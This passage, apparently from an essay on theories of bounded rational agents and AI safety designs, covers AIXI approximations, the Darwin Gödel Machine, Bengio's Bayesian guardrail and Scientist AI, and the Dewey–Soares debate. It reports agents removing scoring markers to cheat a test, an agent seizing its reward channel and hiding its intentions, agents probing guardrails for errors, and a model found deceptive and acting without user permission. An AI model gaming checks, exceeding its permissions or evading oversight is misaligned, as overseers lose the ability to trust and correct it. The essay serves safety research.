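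Foster gives the example of an agent that manages a company's cloud computing. When it detects an anomaly, it may pay for extra machines and diagnostic tools, and its owners may not notice until the bill has exceeded their budget. An operating system can stop a program at a fixed limit, but it has no information about the value of the program's goal. The problem Foster describes is metareasoning, and practitioners do not appear to be using a general solution to it, although one position paper cannot establish this for the whole field.

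### A version of AIXI that runs

Some researchers have built agents by starting from a theory and simplifying it. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues did this for AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent. They replaced its two parts, prediction by a weighted mixture of models and planning over possible futures, with versions that could run on a workstation.

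For prediction, they replaced the set of all programs with a set of decision trees that predict the next bit from the most recent ones. The simplest tree ignores the past. Another might check the last bit and, if it is a 1, also check the bit before it. A tree is either a single prediction or a split on one bit that leads to two smaller trees, so the number of trees that look back at most D bits is

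N(D) = N(D − 1)² + 1, with N(0) = 1

This gives 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 trees for depths of 1 to 5. On several tests the agent looked back as far as 96 bits, which allows far too many trees for any computer to list. Context tree weighting, a method from data compression, calculates their weighted average without listing them. It shares work between the trees, so each new bit requires updating only about a hundred stored values. Simpler trees have more weight, as shorter programs do in AIXI.

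The agent plans by simulating possible futures with its learned model, running more simulations for actions that look promising. In one test, it played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise chooses at random.

An agent that notices this can win by playing paper after each loss to rock. The best strategy is to play scissors in all the other rounds. Scissors breaks even against random play but loses to rock a third of the time, and each of those losses sets up a certain win. A quarter of all rounds are then certain wins, so the average score is 0.25 a round, compared with 0.10 for an agent that plays at random in the other rounds. After 10,000 rounds of experience, Veness and colleagues' agent scored 0.25, using about 2.5 seconds of search per move.

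Their hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them harmless.

The agent also has a mathematical guarantee. If one of its models is exactly right and starts with weight w, the expected total of its squared prediction errors is at most ln(1/w), however long it runs. For a weight of one in a thousand, that is 6.9. The guarantee is of little use if none of the trees predicts the environment well, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. Although the agent descends directly from AIXI, it relied on a heuristic for one of an agent's most important decisions, when to explore. Following the theory would have taken too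 much computation, so the agent acted at random some of the time, and less often as it gained experience.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change is worthwhile. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the rewriting but replaced the proof with tests, because they considered proof impossible in practice for most changes. Even a seemingly helpful change, such as a new testing tool, may suit one programming agent but confuse another.

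Their system starts with a single programming agent, which consists of a fixed language model and a short program that lets the model run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score makes an agent more likely to be the parent, and having many successors already makes it less likely, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
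2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at a benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts some benchmark tasks, with more tasks if it does well on the first few. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive lets the search recover from changes that make an agent worse at first. In one run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents. Zhang and colleagues also tested one version that kept only the latest agent and another in which the original agent made all the modifications. Both did worse than the full system.

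Each run lasted 80 rounds. The best agents had learned to replace part of a file instead of rewriting all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, with the model used in the run (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, same agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, same agents with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
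| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real problems in Python software, and Polyglot has shorter exercises in several programming languages. The gains with other language models suggest that the new code was useful in general.

The two Polyglot results illustrate what an agent loses by giving up proof. An agent that can solve 31% of all the tasks will score between about 24% and 37% on a random 50 of them roughly two-thirds of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of many agents therefore tends to select one whose score was partly luck, which probably explains part of the drop from 38.0% to 30.7%.

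Tests can also reward the wrong thing. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the language model from inventing the results of tools it had never used. Their scoring program relied on markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it really used a tool. A marker in the model's ordinary text meant that the model had invented the tool use. One agent got a perfect score of 2 by removing the markers, which its instructions prohibited, while the model still invented results. The best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67. The agents could not see the scoring program in this run, and cheating was more common when they could.

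SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its standing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because an OpenAI model did not solve them consistently. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In one case, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that recent models from three companies could reproduce the original solutions, or details of the problems, for some tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

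These faults make 50% a poor estimate of the share of real programming problems the agent could solve, but they do not explain the rise from 20%. Faulty tests lower the scores of the starting agent and its successors alike. The language model stayed the same throughout, so it cannot have memorised more solutions, though better tools may have helped it use what it remembered.

A comparison with later models favours Sutton's view. GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 59.9% on a version of the benchmark that gives the model only a command line, according to Epoch AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed about two weeks to reach 50% by improving the code around an older model. The tasks differ somewhat, and the newer model may have seen more of the solutions in training, but a better network seems to have made much of that improvement unnecessary. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not improve its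 network or its procedure for choosing parents, whereas Schmidhuber's machine could in principle rewrite all of its software.

The original theory has still influenced later designs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which approximates the Gödel machine by guiding its search with the productivity of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. Clade productivity is closer to Schmidhuber's criterion than an agent's own score is, because the value of a rewrite includes the later rewrites it makes possible. The theory supplied a better quantity to estimate, though the system still estimates it from tests.

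### Do trained networks approximate an ideal reasoner?

One could object that the most successful systems are principled after all, because training pushes them towards what an ideal reasoner would do. A sound mathematical argument supports this.

Suppose a network learns to predict coin flips. Half of the sequences in its training data come from coins that land heads 80% of the time, and half from coins that land heads 20% of the time. After seeing one head, a Bayesian reasoner would be 80% sure that the coin favours heads, and would give another head a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The network isn't told about the two kinds of coin or Bayes' rule. But 68% of the training sequences that begin with a head continue with another, so predicting 68% minimizes the network's loss.

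For any training data, if the true probabilities of the next symbol are p and a network predicts q, the network's expected loss is the entropy of p plus the divergence of q from p. The entropy does not depend on the network, and the divergence is zero only when q equals p. A network with the lowest possible loss would therefore make the same predictions as a Bayesian reasoner whose prior matched the training data.

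This helps explain why one training method works on so many problems, but real networks do not reach the lowest possible loss. If the task were to label 500-digit numbers as prime or composite, the ideal reasoner would always be right, while a network of limited size would have to guess many of the labels. Bounded optimality is therefore the relevant ideal for the network, and training may not reach that either.

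An approximation is also informative only if we know how good it is. Even a chess player who moves at random approximates a perfect player, though very badly. Veness and colleagues could bound their agent's prediction errors because they knew which models it averaged and how it weighted them. Nobody has a comparable bound for a large language model working on an unfamiliar problem.

The argument also applies only to data like the training data. If every training sequence had 20 flips, training would not determine what the network predicts after 1,000. In the conversation that MIRI published, Yudkowsky accepted statistical guarantees when every trial is an independent draw from the same distribution, but doubted that they could be extended to new circumstances. An agent faces new circumstances when it takes on longer projects or gains new powers.

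Researchers can test the objection on problems like the coins, where they can calculate the ideal prediction and measure how far the network's prediction is from it. For writing software or doing research, nobody can calculate what an ideal agent with the same computing power would do, so nobody knows how close today's systems are to that ideal.

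## AI designs that would rest on such a theory

An engineer who knows how far a system can fall short of its ideal can guarantee something about its behaviour. Several research groups want to build AI systems with such guarantees. Their proposals draw on the theories described so far and are subject to the same limits on computation.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification in that world model.

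In a simple example with illustrative figures, a pump can give a patient at most 10 units of a drug an hour, the patient's body removes at least 20% of the drug every hour, and more than 50 units in the body is toxic. If the body holds at most 50 units now, in an hour it will hold at most 0.8 × 50 + 10 = 50. A patient who starts with none of the drug can therefore never go over the limit, whatever doses the pump's controller chooses, even if the controller is a neural network that nobody understands.

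Testing the pump on many patients would give weaker assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% a decade. Better materials presumably helped too.

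The strongest form of the guarantee is a proof that the system always meets the specification. A weaker form is an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't, and a still weaker one is an estimate of that bound that becomes correct as computing power grows. The weaker forms allow for limited computation, but the last is only asymptotic, so an estimate made with today's computing power could still be badly wrong.

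Engineers can already prove properties of small systems like the pump. A similar proof for a general-purpose assistant would need a world model of everything the assistant might affect, and none of the leading assistants comes with such a proof.

### Bounding the probability of harm

If nobody knows which world model is right, a verifier can consider many of them. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) show how to do this with Bayesian updating. They start with a list of theories, each of which gives probabilities for every observation and for harm from each action. They assume that one theory on the list is true and has a prior probability above zero. They then seek an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory, without knowing which one it is.

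The proof depends on how far the true theory's probability can fall as evidence comes in. Suppose the true theory is that a coin lands heads half the time, a rival theory is that it lands heads 90% of the time, and both start with a probability of 1/2. The reciprocal of the true theory's probability starts at 2. After a head, the true theory's probability is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.357, and the reciprocal is 2.8. After a tail, the probability is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.833, and the reciprocal is 1.2. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average reciprocal is still 2.

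Bengio and colleagues prove that this reciprocal never grows on average, for any list of theories. It therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who plays only fair games. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, because a higher chance would mean an average profit. In the same way, the reciprocal has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below

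δ × (its prior probability)

however long the agent runs.

A guardrail, meaning a program that can block an agent's actions, can use this result. The designer picks a cut-off α slightly below that value, and the guardrail keeps every theory whose current probability is at least α. (The rule in the paper keeps a few more.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always among those kept, so

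P(harm, given the true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm) given any theory kept

Suppose an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the guardrail blocks any action whose probability of harm might exceed 5%. There are three theories about the patch, each with a prior of at least 10%. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%, so the designer chooses 0.4%. (The figures are again illustrative.)

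| Theory | Current probability | Chance that the patch causes an outage |
|---|---|---|
| The patch is harmless | 90% | 0.1% |
| It overloads one server | 9% | 2% |
| It corrupts a shared database | 1% | 60% |

The chance of an outage, averaged over the theories, is 0.87%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the patch. The cautious guardrail keeps all three theories, calculates an upper limit of 60% for that chance, and blocks the patch.

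Such caution can make an agent useless. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game with ten options, whose average rewards depend on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones. If a reward is too high, the game explodes and kills the agent, so pursuing reward is risky. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail blocked very little and the agent often died. At settings in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average.

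There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005. The guarantee so applies only at the very cautious end of the range. It also covers each action separately. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%.

### When a network estimates the probabilities

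A computer can calculate the exact probabilities of 1,024 theories. But if the hidden list had 100 entries instead of ten, there would be about 10³⁰ theories, and a theory of the real world would need far more than 100 entries. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the probabilities, but leave open how to correct for the network's errors.

Those errors can void the guarantee even when they are small. Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 90.7%, 9% and 0.3% to the three theories about the patch. Each estimate is within one percentage point of the exact value, and the error adds only about 0.007 bits to the network's average loss. But 0.3% is below the cut-off of 0.4%, so the guardrail drops the theory about the database. Under the remaining theories, the chance of an outage is at most 2%, so the guardrail allows the patch, even though the chance is 60% if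 the dropped theory is true.

The theorem no longer applies, because its proof relies on exact updating to keep the true theory's probability from falling too far. Training does not guarantee the same for the network's estimate of that probability.

If the designer could prove that the network never understates a theory's probability by more than a factor of four, a cut-off of 0.1% would restore the guarantee, though the guardrail would block more actions. A low average loss does not prove such a bound, because it allows large relative errors about improbable theories. Those errors matter here because the true theory may start out improbable. In a prior like AIXI's, a true theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down starts with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be smaller than that.

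The agent may also look for the network's mistakes, a problem that Bengio and colleagues list as open. If a network wrongly clears one in every 10,000 dangerous actions, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 50,000 dangerous actions has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one through. A guardrail that is accurate on typical actions may therefore fail against an agent that searches for its mistakes.

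### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced Bengio's more ambitious plan, called Scientist AI. He wants to build a powerful AI system that predicts but has no goals of its own. People could use it for research and as a guardrail for other AI systems. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he launched in June 2025, is developing it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe four components:

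- **Labelled data.** A program rewrites the training text to separate facts from claims. If a website states that the Earth is flat, the record becomes "this website stated that the Earth is flat". Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements count as facts.
- **The Predictor.** A neural network estimates the probability that a statement is true, aiming at the Bayesian posterior given the data. To explain why someone made a claim, it must consider whether the claim is true, which is meant to stop it from merely imitating people.
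- **The Explainer.** Calculating the posterior exactly would mean considering every possible explanation. A second model instead proposes a few relevant statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates their probabilities and averages over several such sets.
- **The guardrail.** Ordinary code withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much.

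Training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose that publishing a forecast above 50% for a bank run would frighten depositors and make the run 95% likely, while a lower forecast would leave it 5% likely. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would then both be accurate. A system rewarded for accuracy after publication could learn to cause whichever outcome was easier to predict. In Scientist AI, the code around the Predictor would choose between the two forecasts by an explicit rule, such as preferring the less harmful one.

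The main safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm too much even behind its guardrail. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, when the network's weights are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that fraction at any level. Then, at every step of training,

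P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

If R is one in a million and C is 100, the limit is 1 in 10,000. The limit holds because the dangerous fraction is at most C × R at each level of loss, so the average over all levels is too.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of producing a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. That estimate depends almost entirely on those conditions. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users, and the guardrail must misjudge 100 of its messages to each user, or 10,000 in total. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

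They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the errors are unlikely to be independent, since the same weights produce all of a network's answers. If one Predictor in 10,000 had a blind spot that caused every one of these errors, R would be at least 1 in 10,000. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Tests could show that R is too large but could not certify that it is small.

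The theorem also doesn't cover harm from unintentional errors caused by too little data or computation, such as the one small error made by the network that misjudged the patch, which had no goal. For such errors, Bengio and colleagues rely on safety margins and on the system declining to answer when it is unsure. They assume that more training brings the Predictor close to the exact posterior on almost all the questions it typically faces. They accept that it may still be overconfident about rare questions, which an agent looking for loopholes would seek out.

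So far Scientist AI is mostly a design. The 2026 paper gives requirements for the program that labels the data but not a finished algorithm, and it has no experiments with a trained Predictor. The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, so training would be more expensive. LawZero has funding to try to build it. It began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and in September 2026 it announced another C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero will spend the new money on researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure.

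### Kosoy's bounds for agents with partial theories

The bound on harm assumes that the true theory is on the list. Bengio and colleagues (2024) show what can happen if it isn't. Suppose a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, and the agent's only theories are that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. The agent is over 99.9% sure of the first theory whenever heads lead by ten, and just as sure of the second whenever tails lead by ten. If the tosses continue forever, it will switch between the two infinitely often.

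Vanessa Kosoy, who developed the optimal polynomial-time estimators described earlier, has a research programme called the learning-theoretic agenda. The aim is to prove limits on how badly an agent can perform under realistic assumptions. These limits usually apply to regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with some standard. If total regret after T rounds is at most 10√T, for example, the average loss per round is at most 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million. Such a bound applies at every finite time, unlike the guarantees for logical induction.

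In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy lets a theory give a range of probabilities instead of a single value. An imaginary opponent may choose any value in the range and change it each round. The theory that the coin lands heads between 30% and 70% of the time is true of the fair coin, even though both precise theories are false. An agent can therefore have a true theory of an environment too complicated for it to model completely.

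The agent chooses the option with the best worst case. If one option pays $1 with a probability between 40% and 60%, and another pays $1 with a probability between 30% and 90%, it takes the first, which is worth at least 40 cents on average. This standard is pessimistic, since the second option could be worth as much as 90 cents. Kosoy proves upper limits on how far the agent falls short of the 40 cents when it has to learn the ranges from experience, and lower limits that no learning method can beat.

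A regret bound limits how many rounds an agent needs, but each round may still require an impractical amount of computation. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses this problem. Other work extends the approach beyond Kosoy's original setting. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) covers a broader class of decisions, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage over standard learning agents in the worst case. This work is still far from producing an agent that writes software or does research.

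Irreversible actions are another difficulty. In Hutter's example of heaven and hell, no agent can have a useful regret bound, because one wrong action loses everything. Kosoy has studied agents that can avoid such mistakes by handing some decisions to a trusted adviser.

### Heuristic arguments about neural networks

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, want to predict how an existing neural network will behave by analysing its weights, rather than design a new kind of agent. A full proof about a large network would probably be far too long to find, so they look for a weaker kind of argument.

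*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the observation that mathematicians often treat two quantities as independent until they find a reason not to. Suppose a network does something dangerous only if two internal signals are both high, and each is high on one input in 1,000. If we presume the signals are independent, we estimate that the dangerous behaviour occurs on one input in a million. If someone then points out that both signals respond to the same word, the estimate might rise to one in 1,000. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument of this kind gives only the best estimate so far, which later discoveries can change.

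This could take much less computation than testing. A tester would need to run the network on about three million random inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour at least once.

The same idea works for the arithmetic inside a network. Many networks have units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If a unit's input follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, its output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. Suppose another unit adds 100 such outputs, after multiplying half by 0.1 and half by −0.1. If the outputs are independent, the sum has a mean of 0 and a variance of 100 × 0.01 × 0.34 = 0.34. If we treat the sum as another bell curve, we can estimate that it exceeds 3 about once in seven million inputs, without running the network. The sum isn't exactly bell-shaped, and the difference can change the probability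 of extreme values a lot, so a better method also tracks finer details of the sum's shape.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) develops a method of this kind for simple networks with many units in each layer. In both theory and experiments, the method needed substantially less computation than sampling to reach a given accuracy. This is progress on a problem that is hard only because computation is limited. But the networks had random weights, which makes it a good assumption that their units are independent. Training creates relationships between units, and any dangerous behaviour that a network learned would depend on those relationships.

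The general theory is also unfinished. Christiano and colleagues want a procedure, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns an estimate. It should accept good uses of the presumption of independence and reject spurious ones. They list conditions it should meet, but they had no procedure that worked, and a simple version they tried was inadequate. A logical inductor also assigns probabilities without proof, but it learns which methods to trust from their record on earlier questions. The center's researchers instead want an estimate that follows from the structure of one particular network.

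### World models, specifications and lost performance

Critics of these designs doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model. The proof about the drug pump fails for a patient whose damaged kidneys remove only 10% of the drug each hour, because the level could then approach 100 units. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model should use cautious assumptions where there is uncertainty. If it allows for patients who remove as little as 10%, a maximum dose of 5 units an hour keeps everyone below the limit. This works when somebody knows the worst case, but for an AI system that acts across the whole economy, nobody may have thought of the worst case, and the system's own actions will create new situations. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that designers should expect such changes.

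The specification may be as hard to write as the original problem was to solve. Bengio and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They reply that their definition can be imperfect, because the Predictor never pursues it as a goal and can consider several interpretations at once. This is a good reply for the Predictor, but a weaker one when the guardrail supervises a capable agent, because that agent has a reason to look for harmful actions that the definition misses.

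Considering several interpretations does help in one important case, which is telling harm apart from recorded harm. The two look identical in the data until someone tampers with the records, so a system cannot learn to distinguish them beforehand. In the 2024 analysis, the cautious guardrail keeps both interpretations as long as the recording works. If the true theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering.

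Safe designs may also perform worse. With the pump's lower dose, a patient with healthy kidneys never gets more than 25 units, which might be too little to treat the illness. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest letting the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. For Scientist AI, the 2026 paper argues that labelling the data removes no information, so a good enough Predictor could in principle do anything a language model's predictions make possible. The paper does not test this claim.

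Adding a guardrail to an existing agent would sacrifice less performance than replacing the agent. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail, alongside independent checks and controls on what the agent can do. For example, if an agent proposed a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the consequences before the patch was applied. The agent would still be a heuristic system, though, and the other controls would have to catch whatever the Predictor missed.

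## Is the theory worth more or less once heuristic systems lead?

A developer who puts a guardrail around a heuristic agent still has to judge whether the combination is safe enough. This judgement matters more as agents become more capable, so a theory of bounded agents may become more valuable as heuristic systems take the lead. But the theory may not describe those systems at all, and then their lead would make it less valuable.

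### The case that it gains value

The argument that the theory gains value has four premises:

1. The first advanced AI systems will be heuristic.
2. Their builders won't be able to say why the systems should behave well outside tests.
3. A theory of bounded agents would give the builders either a different design or a standard for judging the systems they have.
4. The builders will have time to use the theory, and will be willing to.

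The record so far supports the first premise. Soares and Fallenstein argued for the second and third in 2014. They thought people might build superintelligent systems out of poorly understood heuristics, but would probably be unable to align them. Even extensive testing would not be enough, because such systems might find strategies that their programmers had never imagined. A general theory of reliable decision-making would help people "design and evaluate safe heuristic approaches", even if it was too idealised to run. Without one, people would have to judge real systems by intuition.

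*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) reports a contrary view from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who reasons that people competent enough to design advanced AI would also be competent enough to test it. Tests do catch serious faults. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and too ready to act without the user's permission.

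But harm can also happen during a test. Two months earlier, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Pinker's argument also assumes that the tests resemble the situations that matter, and nobody can check this for situations they haven't thought of.

### What a theory that nobody can run is good for

Soares and Fallenstein use Shannon's account of chess as an example of a theory that is useful even though it can't be applied directly. In an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position. Poe lacked Shannon's idea of a tree of moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but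 without this idea people would have had little reason to trust any formula for scoring positions.

AIXI shows how a theory can expose a flaw in a design before anyone builds it. The agent maximises the reward it observes, and Soares and Fallenstein point out that a very capable such agent would tend to seize control of the channel that delivers the reward. Suppose doing its job yields a reward of 0.8 per cycle, while tampering with the channel yields nothing for 10 cycles and 1 per cycle after that. Tampering then yields more total reward over any period longer than 50 cycles. Penalties for tampering would only give the agent a reason to hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

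This conclusion can be reached without an experiment, and it applies both to AIXI and to a neural network that pursues observed reward. In one small example, one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents raised its score by removing the markers that the scoring program relied on.

Some flaws might never show up in ordinary development. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. An agent that considers only what its action causes will betray, because it can't influence the copy and gains 2 by betraying if the copy cooperates and 1 if it doesn't. The copy reasons identically, so each gets 1. But because the two always act alike, the only possible outcomes are 1 each and 3 each.

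Decision theorists disagree about whether betrayal is a mistake here. Soares and Fallenstein think it is. They also think an agent that habitually betrays could still become smarter than people, so developers might never have to correct the habit. But they had no full replacement for causal reasoning. For example, it was unclear how an agent should treat an opponent whose choice matches its own only 98% of the time.

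These examples support a modest form of the third premise. The theory gave people concepts and warnings, but no standard for testing whether a particular neural network was good enough.

### Dewey's three percentages

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained why he doubted that highly reliable agent design would help much. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI was an unsatisfactory account of good reasoning, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI system if they had no description of how it worked that made them confident in it. But he doubted that MIRI's programme would produce such a description, and he gave rough numerical estimates of his doubts.

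| Dewey's estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 25% | The chance that the theory will apply to early advanced AI systems |
| 20% | The chance that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned AI in time, if they did little other alignment research |
| 10% | The same chance, allowing for other alignment research |

The fall from 20% to 10% implies that other research would have made the theory unnecessary in half the cases where it would otherwise have helped.

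The 10% figure applies only if the theory has already matured. The chance that research on the theory will help in this way is therefore 10% times the chance that it matures in time. For illustration, a 30% chance of maturing in time gives 3%, and a 5% chance gives 0.5%. Even a small chance can justify some research if the stakes are high and few people are doing it. Dewey wanted to fund some of the work for roughly this reason, and thought MIRI was about the right size.

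He expected a poor fit partly because he knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix the system's problems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

Dewey also worried that practical approximations would lose the properties that made the theory attractive. The guardrail for software patches shows how easily this can happen, since an error of less than one percentage point in a theory's probability voided the guarantee. Even an accurate description of a neural network as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor might be useless, because it might not explain how the network works or when it will fail.

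Other researchers' reactions added to Dewey's doubts. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, which its own technical advisers also assessed. The reviews left the organisation with the tentative impression that the work had little potential to reduce risks from AI. Dewey acknowledged MIRI's work on decision theory as a counterexample, because he considered it a significant advance in philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up. But he had heard good reports of it from philosophers who had studied it closely, and had heard nothing comparable about the rest of the programme.

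Much of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different from the machine learning of 2017. Suppose he gave this a 40% chance, and thought the theory would apply to half of such unfamiliar systems but only a twelfth of familiar ones. That gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1/12 = 25%. Someone who becomes certain that advanced AI will be a large neural network should then lower the estimate to about 8%. (The breakdown is illustrative.)

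So the success of heuristic systems increases the need for a standard but makes this theory less likely to provide one.

### The alternative Dewey preferred

Dewey was about 75% confident that another approach was more promising. Developers would train a system to reason in steps that people had demonstrated or approved, and to consult people in unfamiliar situations. He drew on the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that an AI needs only a vague understanding of people to know that they would not approve of being killed. An AI that was roughly right would ask before doing anything drastic, and the answers would correct its remaining mistakes. Dewey also expected that if a lack of theory did matter, failures in weaker systems would probably reveal it in time.

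Failures have come early, and developers have noticed them but mostly responded with containment. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relied heavily on security and on sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach. This is some evidence that Dewey was too confident that other methods would leave little need for the theory. It isn't a clean test, because he wanted developers to train the reasoning itself, while today's agents learn much of their reasoning from rewards for results.

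Dewey also accepted that some failures might appear only in very capable systems. A system might behave well until it was capable enough to succeed at something its developers would have stopped.

### Soares's replies

Dewey had summarised MIRI as believing that even minor mistakes in an advanced system's design would probably lead to catastrophe. Nate Soares, replying on MIRI's behalf, preferred to say that some early choices seem small but make a system extremely hard to align later.

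He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the beginning. If the character is missing or the text is too long for the space set aside, a program can read or overwrite memory it should not touch, and this was still a major source of security holes decades later.

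Soares did not think that AI software had to be bug-free or proven safe. He expected that a seriously flawed design would either not work or be obviously misaligned in a way its developers could not fix in a reasonable time. GPT-6.1 Astra partly fits the description of a system whose developers can see that it is misaligned. But OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base, so the problem may be fixable.

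Soares replied that AIXI had limited influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used separately, such as tree search and a preference for simple hypotheses. He thought Bayes, Turing and Shannon were better precedents, and that a good theory of logical uncertainty could be useful to machine learning in the way that Bayesian justifications already were. But he picked these successes in hindsight, so we can't use them to estimate what share of basic theories end up being useful.

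Dewey asked which failures a theory of this kind would prevent. Soares answered that MIRI had some in mind, such as a goal that matches the intended one in a weak system but diverges from it in a strong one, or a system with a reason to mislead its programmers. But he did not match each problem in the theory to a particular failure. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons about the world must deal with it, and because people need to understand that reasoning to check which goals the system is working towards.

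This is a reasonable defence of basic science, but it makes the theory's value hard to test. If a theory is supposed to help with many problems in a general way, its failure to help with any one of them is only weak evidence against it.

### One safe agent, or any agent?

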